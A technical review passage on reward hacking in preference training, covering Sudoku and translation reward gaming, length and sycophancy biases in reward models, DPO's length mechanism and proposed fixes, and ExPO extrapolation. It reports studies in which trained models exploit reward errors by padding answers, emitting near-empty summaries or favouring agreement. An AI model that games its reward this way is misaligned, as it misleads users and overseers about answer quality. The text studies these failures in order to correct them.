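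Ordinary test pairs won't reveal the error either, but a training algorithm that searches for high rewards can exploit it. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with Sudoku in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. They trained a classifier to tell valid grids from invalid ones and used its output as the reward for a model that completed partial grids. In 99.9% of the invalid training grids, a number appeared twice among the last nine cells, so checking those cells was almost enough to classify a grid. The classifier was 99.9% accurate on held-out data.

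The completion model soon produced mostly grids with no repeats in the last nine cells, and 92.8% of those grids were invalid. The classifier gave these invalid grids an average reward of 0.983, barely below the 0.999 it gave to valid grids. Invalid grids of this kind had been so rare in the test data that they hardly affected the measured accuracy.

The same paper contains a natural example from machine translation. Expert annotators had marked errors in Chinese-to-English translations, and 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") happened to fall outside the marked passages. The researchers trained a reward on these annotations, then trained a translation model against it with a KL penalty throughout. Over three quarters of the model's translations came to contain an ellipsis. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, was 23.1 at the start and stayed at or below 21.0 afterwards.

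Models can also exploit a reward by making their outputs shorter. For a summarization task, Pang and colleagues used a reward based on whether a summary was faithful to its sources. The shortest summary in the reward's training data had seven tokens, so the data had no examples of how to score shorter ones. An almost empty summary is unlikely to contradict its sources, and after reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the summaries had two tokens or fewer.

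### How much PPO gained from length in 2023

Singhal and colleagues measured how much this mechanism contributed to ordinary RLHF. They used the first generation of open 7B LLaMA models, so their numbers are dated, but their methods still influence research on length bias. They chose three datasets with different kinds of label. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from StackExchange, and upvotes determine which answer counts as chosen. RLCD contains dialogues in which a model wrote both answers under different instructions. For example, the instructions for the rejected answer might include a request to be unhelpful.

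The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset and then ran PPO against it. To measure how reward depended on length, they sampled eight answers to the same prompt and correlated length with reward. They also grouped answers from before and after PPO by length, in bins 20 tokens wide. If PPO had improved the answers in ways unrelated to length, rewards should have risen within each bin. If it had only made them longer, more answers would have fallen into the bins for longer answers, while the reward in each bin stayed the same.

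| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs or examples | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain found within length bins | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of PPO over the SFT model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
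| Win rate of length-only PPO over the SFT model | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, about 98% of the reward gain came from the shift to longer answers. This figure should be treated with some caution because the answers before and after PPO differed so much in length that few length bins contained both. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the lengths overlapped more and the share of the gain within bins rose to 15%, so length still accounted for most of it. The gain on Stack depended less on length, perhaps because the SFT model there already wrote answers close to the length limit.

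The last row of the table comes from a simpler experiment. The researchers discarded the reward model and ran PPO with the reward

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

which is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens. They set L to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A model trained on this reward receives no information about which answers people preferred, yet it matched standard PPO almost exactly.

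The win rates come from language models that simulate human annotators. Such judges can themselves favour length, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the length-only model averaged 118 tokens and beat the SFT model 56% of the time. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest, the answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. The KL penalty may account for the difference. It discourages repetition and other odd text, so a model rewarded for length may have to add description that the SFT model would plausibly have written. Removing the penalty made the answers on WebGPT and RLCD much longer, and the win rates fell to 53% and 51%. I read this as evidence that rewarding length can improve answers as a side effect, provided that something else keeps the text sensible.

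### Attempts to break the link

Singhal and colleagues tried changing PPO by strengthening the KL penalty, penalising length directly, rescaling rewards and removing long outputs from training. These changes often produced shorter answers than standard PPO, but they did not eliminate the increase in length. On WebGPT, for example, rescaling rewards cut the average length from 230 tokens to 128 with almost no change in simulated quality. In every run that worked, however, answers were still longer than the SFT model's and earned less reward than under standard PPO. Removing long outputs failed on two datasets, where the reward did not increase during training, and the length penalty also failed on two.

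The researchers therefore tried three changes to the reward model's training data. Balancing removed pairs until, for each size of length difference, the longer answer won as often as it lost. Augmentation added 25% more pairs, each ranking an answer to the prompt above an answer to an unrelated prompt, which rewards relevance. Truncation kept about half of the data, selected by how confidently an earlier reward model had ranked each pair. Each cell below gives the correlation between reward and length, followed by the reward model's accuracy.

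| Reward model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.72; 61.5% | 0.55; 70% | 0.67; 80% |
| Balancing | −0.13; 52.6% | −0.09; 61.9% | 0.62; 73.1% |
| Augmentation | 0.35; 62.5% | 0.37; 72.6% | 0.43; 80% |
| Truncation | 0.67; 58.8% | 0.31; 59.5% | 0.57; 77.2% |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT, but the resulting reward model was barely more accurate than chance, so the standard model had apparently learned little from that dataset besides length. On Stack, balancing also removed the correlation but left a usable reward model, which shows that reward models can learn features other than length when the data contain them. PPO with this reward model produced answers of 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model, and the simulated annotators preferred them to standard PPO's answers 57% of the time.

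On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62 after balancing, even though length no longer predicted the label. I suspect this is because balancing equalizes length but leaves the other features associated with it. For instance, if requests for unhelpful answers tend to produce curt or evasive replies, a reward model can learn to penalize evasiveness. New evasive answers will usually be short, so the reward would still correlate with length.

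Singhal and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how reward models learn from individual pairs. They trained a reward model for five epochs and, after each epoch except the first, recorded how much higher it scored the chosen answer than the rejected one. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. When the model scored one answer much higher than the other, that answer was usually the longer one, whether or not it was the one labelled as chosen. The model may therefore learn to rely on length from a small set of easy pairs, while the remaining pairs are too hard for it to learn anything else from. A larger reward model, with 13 billion parameters, was only slightly more accurate.

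The direction of the length bias depended on what the labels rewarded. Refusing a harmful request takes few words, and the scores of a reward model trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length. PPO against that model did not lengthen the answers.

### What newer reward models do

Developers have since worked to remove length bias, with mixed results. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on the widely used open Skywork collection, along with three proprietary models acting as judges. They report a 60.1% preference for the verbose version of an answer. On length, the reward models' choices also differed substantially from those of the human majority.

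Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four at or near the state of the art and one older model built on DeBERTa. For school maths questions, they compared an incorrect solution of about 184 words first with a correct one of similar length, then with a correct one padded to about 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

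None of the five models did. The DeBERTa model performed at chance when the solutions had similar lengths, but usually picked the correct one when that solution was padded. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and chose the correct solution less often when it was long, so a short wrong one could score higher. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues think this curation overcorrected.

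The newer models do not penalize length everywhere. On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, the rank correlation between reward and length was 0.61 for DeBERTa and still 0.27 for one of the leading models. Some of that 0.27 may reflect longer answers that were better. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. Singhal and colleagues had found 0.55 to 0.72 in a similar comparison three years earlier. The comparison between the two studies is rough because they used different prompts and different models to write the answers, but the drop is large. A current reward model may therefore favour length, penalize it or do each on different tasks, and a developer can't infer which from the 2023 experiments.

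Replacing learned preferences with explicit criteria doesn't necessarily remove the incentive for longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which answers grew longer under GRPO even though they were graded with a rubric, a checklist of criteria for each answer. Criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the rubric's weight, and longer answers to the same prompt met more of them. There was no such relation for criteria about avoiding something. A checklist that mostly rewards additions will tend to favour longer answers even when every item is reasonable.

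### Lists, agreement and confident tone

Other surface features, some as easy to count as tokens, can bias a reward model in the same way. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold markers, and measures the share of an answer's words that also appear in the question.

A skew towards lists in preference data can reappear in a model. In 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one answer had a list or similar structure, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. In their rewriting experiment, models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time. However, people liked structure too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs.

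The data was skewed much less towards jargon, with the jargon-heavy answer chosen 54.4% of the time, but the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. So the size of a skew in the data poorly predicts how far a reward model's judgement will depart from people's. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data could give a reward model a significant format bias.

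Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right, is harder to separate from quality. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and agreement was often favoured most when the user was right or agreeing was otherwise appropriate. Reward models nevertheless learn to favour agreement too much. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models then preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

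The same study measured the models' preference for a confident tone. With "I'm not entirely sure" added to the start of a correct answer, the models' accuracy in ranking it above an incorrect one fell by an average of 22.6%. Given two incorrect answers, all five models ranked the one without the hedge higher, although it is worse because it doesn't warn the reader that it may be wrong.

The position of an answer in a list also affected rewards, with deviations of 2% to 28% between positions. Resemblance to the writing of particular language models affected them too. Fein and colleagues measured how likely each of ten language models was to produce a given text, compared with the others, and correlated this relative likelihood with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, some positive and some negative. The ten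 came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which also generated many of the answers in open preference datasets.

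## How direct preference optimization turns length into a training signal

DPO trains no separate reward model and never scores a newly written answer, yet models trained with it also become verbose. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) applied DPO to Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, using two datasets in which chosen answers are only slightly longer than rejected ones. The averages are 79.6 and 75.7 tokens in a set of dialogues from Anthropic, and 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of summaries of Reddit posts. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Something in training must amplify this 5% to 8% skew, possibly the DPO loss itself.

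### A reward that adds up over tokens

Because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, the implicit reward of an answer with T tokens is a sum too:

r(x, y) = β · (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_T) = β · T · ρ̄

ρ_t = log [π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

The log-ratio ρ_t compares the trained and reference models' probabilities for token t, given the prompt and the tokens before it. It is positive if training has made the token more likely. The average over the answer is ρ̄. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, write the DPO loss in this token-by-token form. For one pair it is −log σ(Δ), with

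Δ = β · (T_w · ρ̄_w − T_l · ρ̄_l)

where T_w and T_l are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. The loss falls if the model comes to favour the chosen answer's tokens over the rejected one's, which is the intended effect. But it can also fall because the two lengths differ.

Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 200. Before training, every token's log-ratio is 0 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training then raises the log-ratio of every token in both answers to 0.01, which makes each token about 1% more likely. The implicit rewards become 0.1 × 400 × 0.01 = 0.4 and 0.1 × 200 × 0.01 = 0.2. The loss falls to 0.598, although every token's log-ratio rose by the same amount. The model can make this change by taking probability from tokens that appear in neither answer.

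If the 200-token answer is the chosen one, the same change raises the loss to 0.798. To lower the loss to 0.598 while the rejected answer's tokens stay at +0.01, the model would have to raise every token of the chosen answer to +0.03. A short chosen answer therefore needs a larger change per token than a long one to reach the same loss.

This effect of the objective is distinct from the skew in the labels, but the two work together. If training shifts every log-ratio by a small amount c, the slope of the loss at the start is

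dL/dc = −½ β (T_w − T_l)

Pairs with a longer chosen answer push c up, and pairs with a shorter one push it down. If chosen and rejected answers have the same average length, these pushes cancel at first. In UltraFeedback the chosen answers are 42 tokens longer on average, so the slope is −2.1 and the net push is upwards. The labels determine the direction of the push, and the sum over tokens makes it proportional to the difference in length. A separate reward model has to learn from the data that length predicts the label, whereas in DPO the number of tokens is already part of the reward.

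Several methods related to DPO have the same property. Raheja and Pochhi show that DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF all apply some function to the same Δ. IPO, for example, replaces −log σ(Δ) with (Δ − 1)² to reduce overfitting. In the example above, that loss falls from 1 to 0.64, again without the model favoring either answer's tokens.

### Training on longer-chosen and shorter-chosen pairs

Length and labels vary together in ordinary data, so Lu and colleagues took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen answer is longer and one in which it is shorter. They trained the same SFT model, the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2, on each set, once with DPO and once with SamPO, their modification of DPO that compares equal numbers of tokens from the two answers. The table gives the average score on five benchmarks and the score on one of them, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows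 explicit instructions.

| Training pairs | DPO, IFEval | DPO, average | SamPO, IFEval | SamPO, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 43.76 | 51.97 | 44.12 | 52.81 |
| Longer answer chosen | 37.89 | 50.99 | 38.01 | 50.75 |
| Shorter answer chosen | 6.00 | 40.59 | 33.93 | 49.73 |

The SFT model scored 37.17 on IFEval and 49.69 on average, so DPO on the shorter-chosen pairs was much worse than no preference training. IFEval accounts for 6.4 points of the 10.4-point gap between the two DPO averages. Its instructions include minimum lengths, such as writing more than 400 words, and a model that has learned to stop early will fail those. The two DPO models differed by only one point on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

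The implicit rewards also diverged. On a common test set, the reward gap Δ developed similarly whether the model had trained on longer-chosen pairs or on the full dataset. It collapsed after training on shorter-chosen pairs, but became positive with SamPO. The rewards are weaker evidence than the benchmark scores because chosen answers in UltraFeedback tend to be longer, so a model that has learned to prefer short answers will rank many test pairs wrongly under any objective.

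The two subsets contain different prompts and answers, so they may differ in more than length. But training on the same subsets with SamPO, which changes only the loss, narrowed the gap in average scores from 10.4 points to 1.0. This is good evidence that the objective itself contributed to the failure.

It is less clear how DPO turns length into a training signal. Lu and colleagues argue that DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen answer is longer, and that such pairs then contribute more to training. However, DPO scales each update by σ(−Δ), where Δ is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. This factor shrinks as Δ grows, so a larger reward gap on its own would weaken the update, though the long answer also contributes more tokens to it.

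Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, report the opposite pattern. They plotted the DPO loss of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs against the difference in length and found a higher loss when the chosen answer was longer. They conclude that DPO updates the model most strongly on those pairs, which teaches it to write longer answers. The two accounts are compatible if the average log-ratio can have either sign. When training makes the tokens of both answers less likely, the average log-ratio is negative, and multiplying it by a greater length lowers the reward. With log-ratios of −0.01 in the original example, the rewards are −0.4 for the chosen answer and −0.2 for the rejected one, and the loss is 0.798.

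### Self-training on the implicit reward

A model trained with DPO can also act as a reward model, since it and its reference model are enough to compute the implicit reward of a new answer. Length matters more in this use because each additional token tends to add to the reward of the model's own answers. When the trained model samples a token, the expected value of ρ_t is the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and the reference model's, which is never negative.

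In Park and colleagues' Pythia models, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in reward on answers the models wrote themselves. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68, close to what Singhal and colleagues measured in separate reward models, although the methods differ. The relationship persisted in models trained with a length penalty. Park and colleagues attribute it to the models' answers being unlike the training data. Another part of the reason is probably that the implicit reward is summed over tokens.

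DPO alone cannot correct such an error, because it learns only from a fixed set of answers. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theorem that offline methods like DPO need data covering everything the model might write, while online methods, which train on the model's own new answers, need to cover only what the best model would write. But new answers help only if their labels are reliable, and labels based on DPO's implicit reward inherit its length bias.

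In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the implicit reward to create new training pairs. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers from a DPO-trained model, marked the one with the highest implicit reward as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected, and ran DPO again. In the first round, the chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. They then subtracted a fixed penalty per character from the reward before ranking the answers, and searched for the value that brought the average gap closest to zero. With a penalty of 0.023, the chosen answers were on average 21 characters shorter than the rejected ones.

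Models trained on these pairs were compared using AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against reference answers. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would prefer the model's answers if length gave no advantage. The results below are for Zephyr 7B after one round of training on self-generated pairs only.

| Penalty per character | Average answer (characters) | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
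|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,570 | 15.37% | 13.32% |
| 0.023 | 2,109 | 19.31% | 18.88% |
| 0.046 | 876 | 9.08% | 14.40% |

Zephyr started with a win rate of 10.71% and a length-controlled win rate of 12.69%. Self-training without the length penalty raised the win rate by 4.7 points but the length-controlled rate by only 0.6, so most of the apparent gain came from length. Doubling the penalty cut the answers to about a third of their unpenalised length and eliminated most of the improvement.

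Chen and colleagues argue that length bias grows over successive rounds of training, because long answers that win in one round become training examples in the next, and the model then writes still longer ones. Lu and colleagues measured length in a related procedure, which repeats DPO with the latest model as the new reference. Compared with ordinary DPO, this procedure raised the average length of Tulu 2 13B's answers from 372 tokens to 400 and of Pythia's summaries from 54 to 67, but it shortened Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers from 422 to 403.

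Even with the penalty, the gains from self-training did not last. Zephyr's length-controlled win rate reached 20.71% in the second round, with some of the original pairs mixed in, and fell to 14.02% in the third. Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round partly caused the decline.

### Penalising length in the loss

Park and colleagues moved the penalty into DPO itself. They subtracted λ|y| from the reward in the RLHF objective, where |y| is the answer's length in tokens, and repeated the derivation of DPO. The result, known as R-DPO, is

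L_R-DPO = −E[ log σ( Δ + λ|y_w| − λ|y_l| ) ]

The added term penalizes length even though it lowers the loss when the chosen answer is longer. The term does not depend on the model's weights, so for such a pair it accounts for part of the preference in advance and leaves the model less to learn. With λ = 0.01, the value used for one of the dialogue models, a difference of 200 tokens adds or subtracts 2. At the start of training, the weight σ of the update is then 0.12 if the longer answer was chosen and 0.88 if the shorter one was, compared with 0.5 for both pairs in ordinary DPO.

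In the experiments, R-DPO shortened answers considerably without a statistically significant change in win rate at the same β. A high β also keeps answers short, because it holds the model close to its reference. R-DPO models with a low β gave answers as long as those of DPO models with a high β, but their win rates were nearly 20% higher on the dialogues and nearly 15% higher on the summaries.

The penalty also changed the course of training. On the dialogues, ordinary DPO reached its highest win rate in the first tenth of the first epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. Further training lengthened the answers but did not raise the win rate. R-DPO improved throughout two epochs and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO quickly exploited the bias of the GPT-4 judge toward long answers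 and then failed to learn subtler features of quality.

R-DPO keeps the sum over tokens, so length still multiplies any per-token change. Its penalty is also the same for a useful sentence as for padding of equal length, and users have to find a suitable λ by trial. Chen and colleagues tested R-DPO on their skewed self-generated pairs. A λ of 0.02 left the answers slightly longer than with no penalty, at 2,629 characters. A λ of 0.05 cut them to 2,030, but the win rate fell from 19.16% to 16.14%.

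### Averaging or sampling the tokens

SimPO, another method from 2024, replaces the sum with an average and drops the reference model. As Raheja and Pochhi give it, the loss is

L_SimPO = −E[ log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l | x) − m ) ]

where m is a margin by which the chosen answer should win. In the example with 400 and 200 tokens, making every token 1% more likely raises both averages by the same amount, so the loss does not change.

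Length can still affect SimPO indirectly. Shao and colleagues found that models predict the later tokens of an answer more confidently than the early ones, with probabilities of up to 0.9, so a long answer may have a higher average probability because more of its tokens come late. In DPO, dividing by the reference model's probabilities removes much of this difference. The reference model also limits how far training moves the model. SimPO has no reference model, so its training can overshoot. When Lu and colleagues ran SimPO on the Anthropic dialogues, its answers averaged 15 tokens, against 250 for DPO. In one case, SimPO replied only "Sure!" where the preferred answer offered to send links.

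SamPO keeps the reference model and the sum but takes the same number of tokens from each answer:

Δ_SamPO = β · (sum of ρ_t over T_m random tokens of y_w − sum of ρ_t over T_m random tokens of y_l), with T_m = min(T_w, T_l)

In the example, random sampling uses 200 of the chosen answer's 400 tokens and all 200 of the rejected answer's. Both rewards are 0.2, so the loss stays at 0.693. Lu and colleagues also tried averaging the log-ratios and multiplying by the mean length of the two answers. On Tulu 2, this gave a length-controlled win rate of 14.5%, compared with 17.6% for random sampling. They think averaging removes useful variation between tokens. Sampling only the tokens with the largest log-ratios did no better, at 14.3%.

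SamPO does not correct length bias in the labels. If annotators chose elaborate answers, the tokens that make an answer elaborate will still have higher log-ratios, and the model can learn to write more. Tulu 2's answers averaged 262 tokens before preference training, 372 after DPO and 339 after SamPO, so most of the increase remained. On the Reddit summaries, SamPO's outputs were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens compared with 54.

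*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO's optimization is sensitive to length and rewrites the likelihood to separate the preference for verbosity from other preferences. The paper reports better performance with answers 10% to 40% shorter.

### Giving early tokens more weight

Shao and colleagues shrink the contribution of each token according to its position. Their loss for a pair, with positions counted from t = 0, is

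L = −log σ( β Σ dᵗ ρ_t(y_w) − β Σ dᵗ ρ_t(y_l) )

where d is a decay factor slightly below 1. At d = 1 the formula is ordinary DPO. A value of 0.98 worked best with the three models they tested, and values above 1, which favour late tokens, performed worse than DPO. They chose this form after comparing three instruction-tuned models with DPO-trained versions of them. The KL divergence between the two was largest at the start of an answer, so DPO seemed to change the early tokens most.

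With d = 0.98, the weights add up to 50.0 for an answer of 400 tokens and 49.1 for one of 200. The rewards in the example are then almost equal, and the loss falls only from 0.6931 to 0.6927. More of the length effect remains when answers are short. For lengths of 40 and 20 tokens, the weights add up to 27.7 and 16.6, so the longer answer still gets a reward about 1.7 times as large for the same change per token.

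The method also gives a token at position 200 less than 2% of the weight of the first, so a mistake or a needless summary that far into an answer hardly affects the loss. Gradual decay nevertheless worked better than discarding the later tokens altogether, with length-controlled win rates on Gemma 2 9B of 59.7% and 54.7% respectively.

### Comparing the repairs

Lu et al. and Shao et al. tested several of these objectives on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. The first two columns show results from training on UltraFeedback's original answers. For the third, Shao et al. sampled five new answers per prompt from the model and used a separate reward model to pick the best and worst.

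| Objective | Lu and colleagues, original answers | Shao and colleagues, original answers | Shao and colleagues, new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.9% | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| DPO | 23.2% | 40.3% | 47.6% |
| IPO | – | 45.7% | 46.0% |
| R-DPO | 27.4% | – | – |
| SimPO | 31.3% | 0.8% | 50.3% |
| SamPO | 32.0% | 43.1% | 47.2% |
| Temporal decay | – | 43.0% | 53.5% |

The untrained model's score differs by 17 points between the two papers, so the numbers are comparable only within a paper. The rankings also differ. SimPO came close to the best result in the first column but collapsed in the second, with the same starting model and dataset. Its settings may explain the difference. Lu and colleagues found that SimPO collapsed with β = 0.1 and three epochs, so they trained it for one epoch with β = 2.5. Each team was also promoting its own method and may have tuned competitors'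 methods less.

In the second column, IPO outscored both SamPO and temporal decay, even though it has the same sum over tokens as DPO and no correction for length. A higher length-controlled win rate therefore does not prove that a method has removed length bias, since better answers also raise it.

Chat benchmarks can also fail to show losses on other tasks. In Shao and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 78.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, before preference training. It scored 70.5% after DPO, 72.0% with temporal decay and 57.5% after SimPO. But in Lu and colleagues' tests, the score rose from 75.1% to 76.6% with SamPO.

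Human judgements offer some support for the repairs. On 200 AlpacaEval prompts, evaluators preferred temporal decay 116 times and DPO 48 times, and the rest were ties. In Lu and colleagues' evaluation of a 72-billion-parameter model, annotators rated 78.2% of SamPO's answers acceptable, compared with 72.0% of DPO's.

The models in these comparisons date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The problem remains, and in 2026 Raheja and Pochhi still describe length hacking as common to all methods of preference training. The choice of training answers may matter as much as the choice of loss. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, replacing UltraFeedback's answers with the model's own raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by 7.3 points, while the better of the two length fixes that worked on the original answers raised it by 2.8. The new pairs also had a length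 bias, because the reward model that selected them tended to score longer answers higher.

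## How extrapolating weights is meant to improve an aligned model

ExPO edits a model's weights after training, whereas R-DPO, SamPO and the other repairs change the training itself. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*. The 2025 revision, retitled *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, gives a different argument for why it should work.

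The idea came from interpolation. When they blended the weights of an SFT model and its aligned successor, the blends usually earned rewards between those of the two models. The aligned model might then itself be a blend of the SFT model and some better model that nobody had trained. If it lies a fraction s of the way from the SFT model to the better one, the better model has the weights

θ2 = θ0 + Δθ/s = θ1 + αΔθ, with α = 1/s − 1

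If the aligned model is two thirds of the way there, α is 0.5, and if it is halfway, α is 1. Nobody knows s in advance, or whether the line contains a better model at all, so ExPO finds α by trial:

1. Subtract the SFT model's weights from the aligned model's to get Δθ.
2. Choose a few values of α and build the model θ1 + αΔθ for each.
3. Let each of these models answer about 1,000 held-out prompts, taken from UltraFeedback's development set.
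4. Score the answers with a reward model and average the scores.
5. Keep the α with the highest average.

The search only requires generating and scoring text, so one 24 GB graphics card is enough for a 7B model. Zheng and colleagues used four 80 GB cards to train a model of that size.

The reward model in step 4 was an open 7B model that ranked near the top of RewardBench at the time. It was not used to label the data or train the models, which reduces the risk that ExPO exploits errors in the reward that shaped Δθ. But reward models can share errors. If this model and the original labels both favour length, the search may select an α partly because it makes answers longer.

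The chosen α is also only the best of the values tried. For the released models, the search stopped at 0.5, and seven of the twelve did best at that value, so a larger α might have worked better for them.

### Two versions of the first-order argument

Write Q(θ) for how well a model with weights θ satisfies human preferences. Over a short enough distance, a smooth function is close to a straight line. The 2024 paper applies this at the aligned model:

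Q(θ1 + αΔθ) ≈ Q(θ1) + α ∇Q(θ1)·Δθ

The gradient ∇Q(θ1) gives the rate at which quality changes with each weight. Its dot product with Δθ is the slope of quality along the line at the aligned model. If that slope is positive, a small enough α improves the model.

The 2025 paper uses the slope at the SFT model instead. One can get this version by approximating Q at both θ1 and θ1 + αΔθ from the same starting point, θ0, and subtracting:

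Q(θ1 + αΔθ) ≈ Q(θ1) + α ∇Q(θ0)·Δθ

Under the same approximation, ∇Q(θ0)·Δθ equals Q(θ1) − Q(θ0), the improvement from preference training. The argument is attractive because a developer can measure that improvement. If training raised quality by 10 points, extrapolating with α = 0.5 should add another 5.

However, the slope at θ0 describes how quality changes near the SFT model, while ExPO takes its step from the aligned model. Suppose quality along the line between them is 2γ − 1.5γ², where γ = 0 is the SFT model and γ = 1 the aligned model. The slope at the SFT model is +2, and training has raised quality from 0 to 0.5. But quality peaks at γ = 0.67 and then falls, so the slope at the aligned model is −1. Extrapolating with α = 0.1 lowers quality to 0.39, while the formula with the slope at θ0 predicts a rise to 0.70.

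If quality is instead 3γ − γ², the slope is +3 at the SFT model (θ0) and +1 at the aligned model (θ1). Quality now keeps rising with extrapolation until α = 0.5. In both examples the slope at θ0 is positive and preference training improved the model, so a developer needs the slope at θ1 to decide whether to extrapolate.

Zheng and colleagues (2024) therefore have to argue that the slope at θ1 is positive. They assume that quality rises steadily from θ0 to θ1 and that training stops before the peak. They justify the second assumption by arguing that the KL penalty limits how much the model changes and that labels on finished answers carry little information about how the weights should change. The blended models' rewards fall between those of θ0 and θ1, which supports the first assumption but can't show how far beyond θ1 the peak lies.

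In practice, the search estimates the slope at θ1, at least for quality as the reward model measures it, by comparing the average reward at α = 0.1 with that at α = 0. The first-order argument gives a reason to try extrapolation, but the decision to use it depends on the measured rewards.

### Whether the steps are small enough

Both versions require short steps. Zheng and colleagues rely on the observation that preference training typically changes the weights only slightly and adds no new knowledge to the model.

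The 2024 paper says the KL penalty keeps the change small. But β was only 0.01 in the controlled runs, so the penalty was weak, and the low learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ probably explains much of why the change was small.

The linear approximation can be inaccurate even over a small distance if quality curves sharply enough. ExPO also multiplies the distance by α. For the fully trained model, α is 0.3, so the additional step is shorter than the change made by training. For a model that had barely begun training, the best α was 25.

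### Extrapolating from partly trained models

The controlled experiment tests how ExPO depends on the amount of preference training. Zheng and colleagues trained one SFT model, zephyr-7b-sft, with DPO on different shares of UltraFeedback. Every run made one pass over its data in batches of 128 pairs, so the number of training steps was proportional to the amount of data. Training on the full dataset took about 480 steps, and training on 20% took about 95.

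The table gives the best α and the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 before and after ExPO. The SFT model's rate was 8.7%. The last column applies the linear argument to these rates by multiplying α by the improvement over the SFT model.

| Share of steps | Best α | Before ExPO | After ExPO | Gain (points) | Gain if linear (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 9.1% | 14.7% | 5.6 | 10.0 |
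| 10% | 8.0 | 10.4% | 16.3% | 5.9 | 13.6 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 12.9% | 21.3% | 8.4 | 10.5 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 14.6% | 16.6% | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 17.3% | 20.2% | 2.9 | 2.6 |

After extrapolation, the model trained for 20% of the steps beat the fully trained model by 4 points. It also beat the fully trained model with ExPO by 1.1 points, but a gap that small between single runs is weak evidence.

The linear prediction is close for the full run and the 40% run, where α is small. At α = 8 it is more than twice the actual gain. One would expect this pattern if quality rises along the line but flattens out. The comparison is rough because the search maximized the reward model's score rather than the win rate, and because the prediction for the 5% run multiplies an improvement of only 0.4 points by 25.

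ExPO chooses α using 1,000 development prompts that the original models never saw. To check whether this extra data explains the gains, Zheng and colleagues trained each model further on the development set, including its preference labels. This raised the 20% model's average reward from 4.37 to 4.46, while ExPO raised it to 6.08. The comparison favours ExPO somewhat because the rewards were measured on the same prompts used to choose α, but AlpacaEval's prompts were not used for that choice.

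With 20% of the data, a higher learning rate or more epochs raised the reward, but not as high as applying ExPO to the model from the default run did. Applying ExPO to these more aggressively trained models also gave a lower peak reward. Zheng and colleagues think these models had overfitted and learned spurious features such as length.

### Why longer training leaves less to extrapolate

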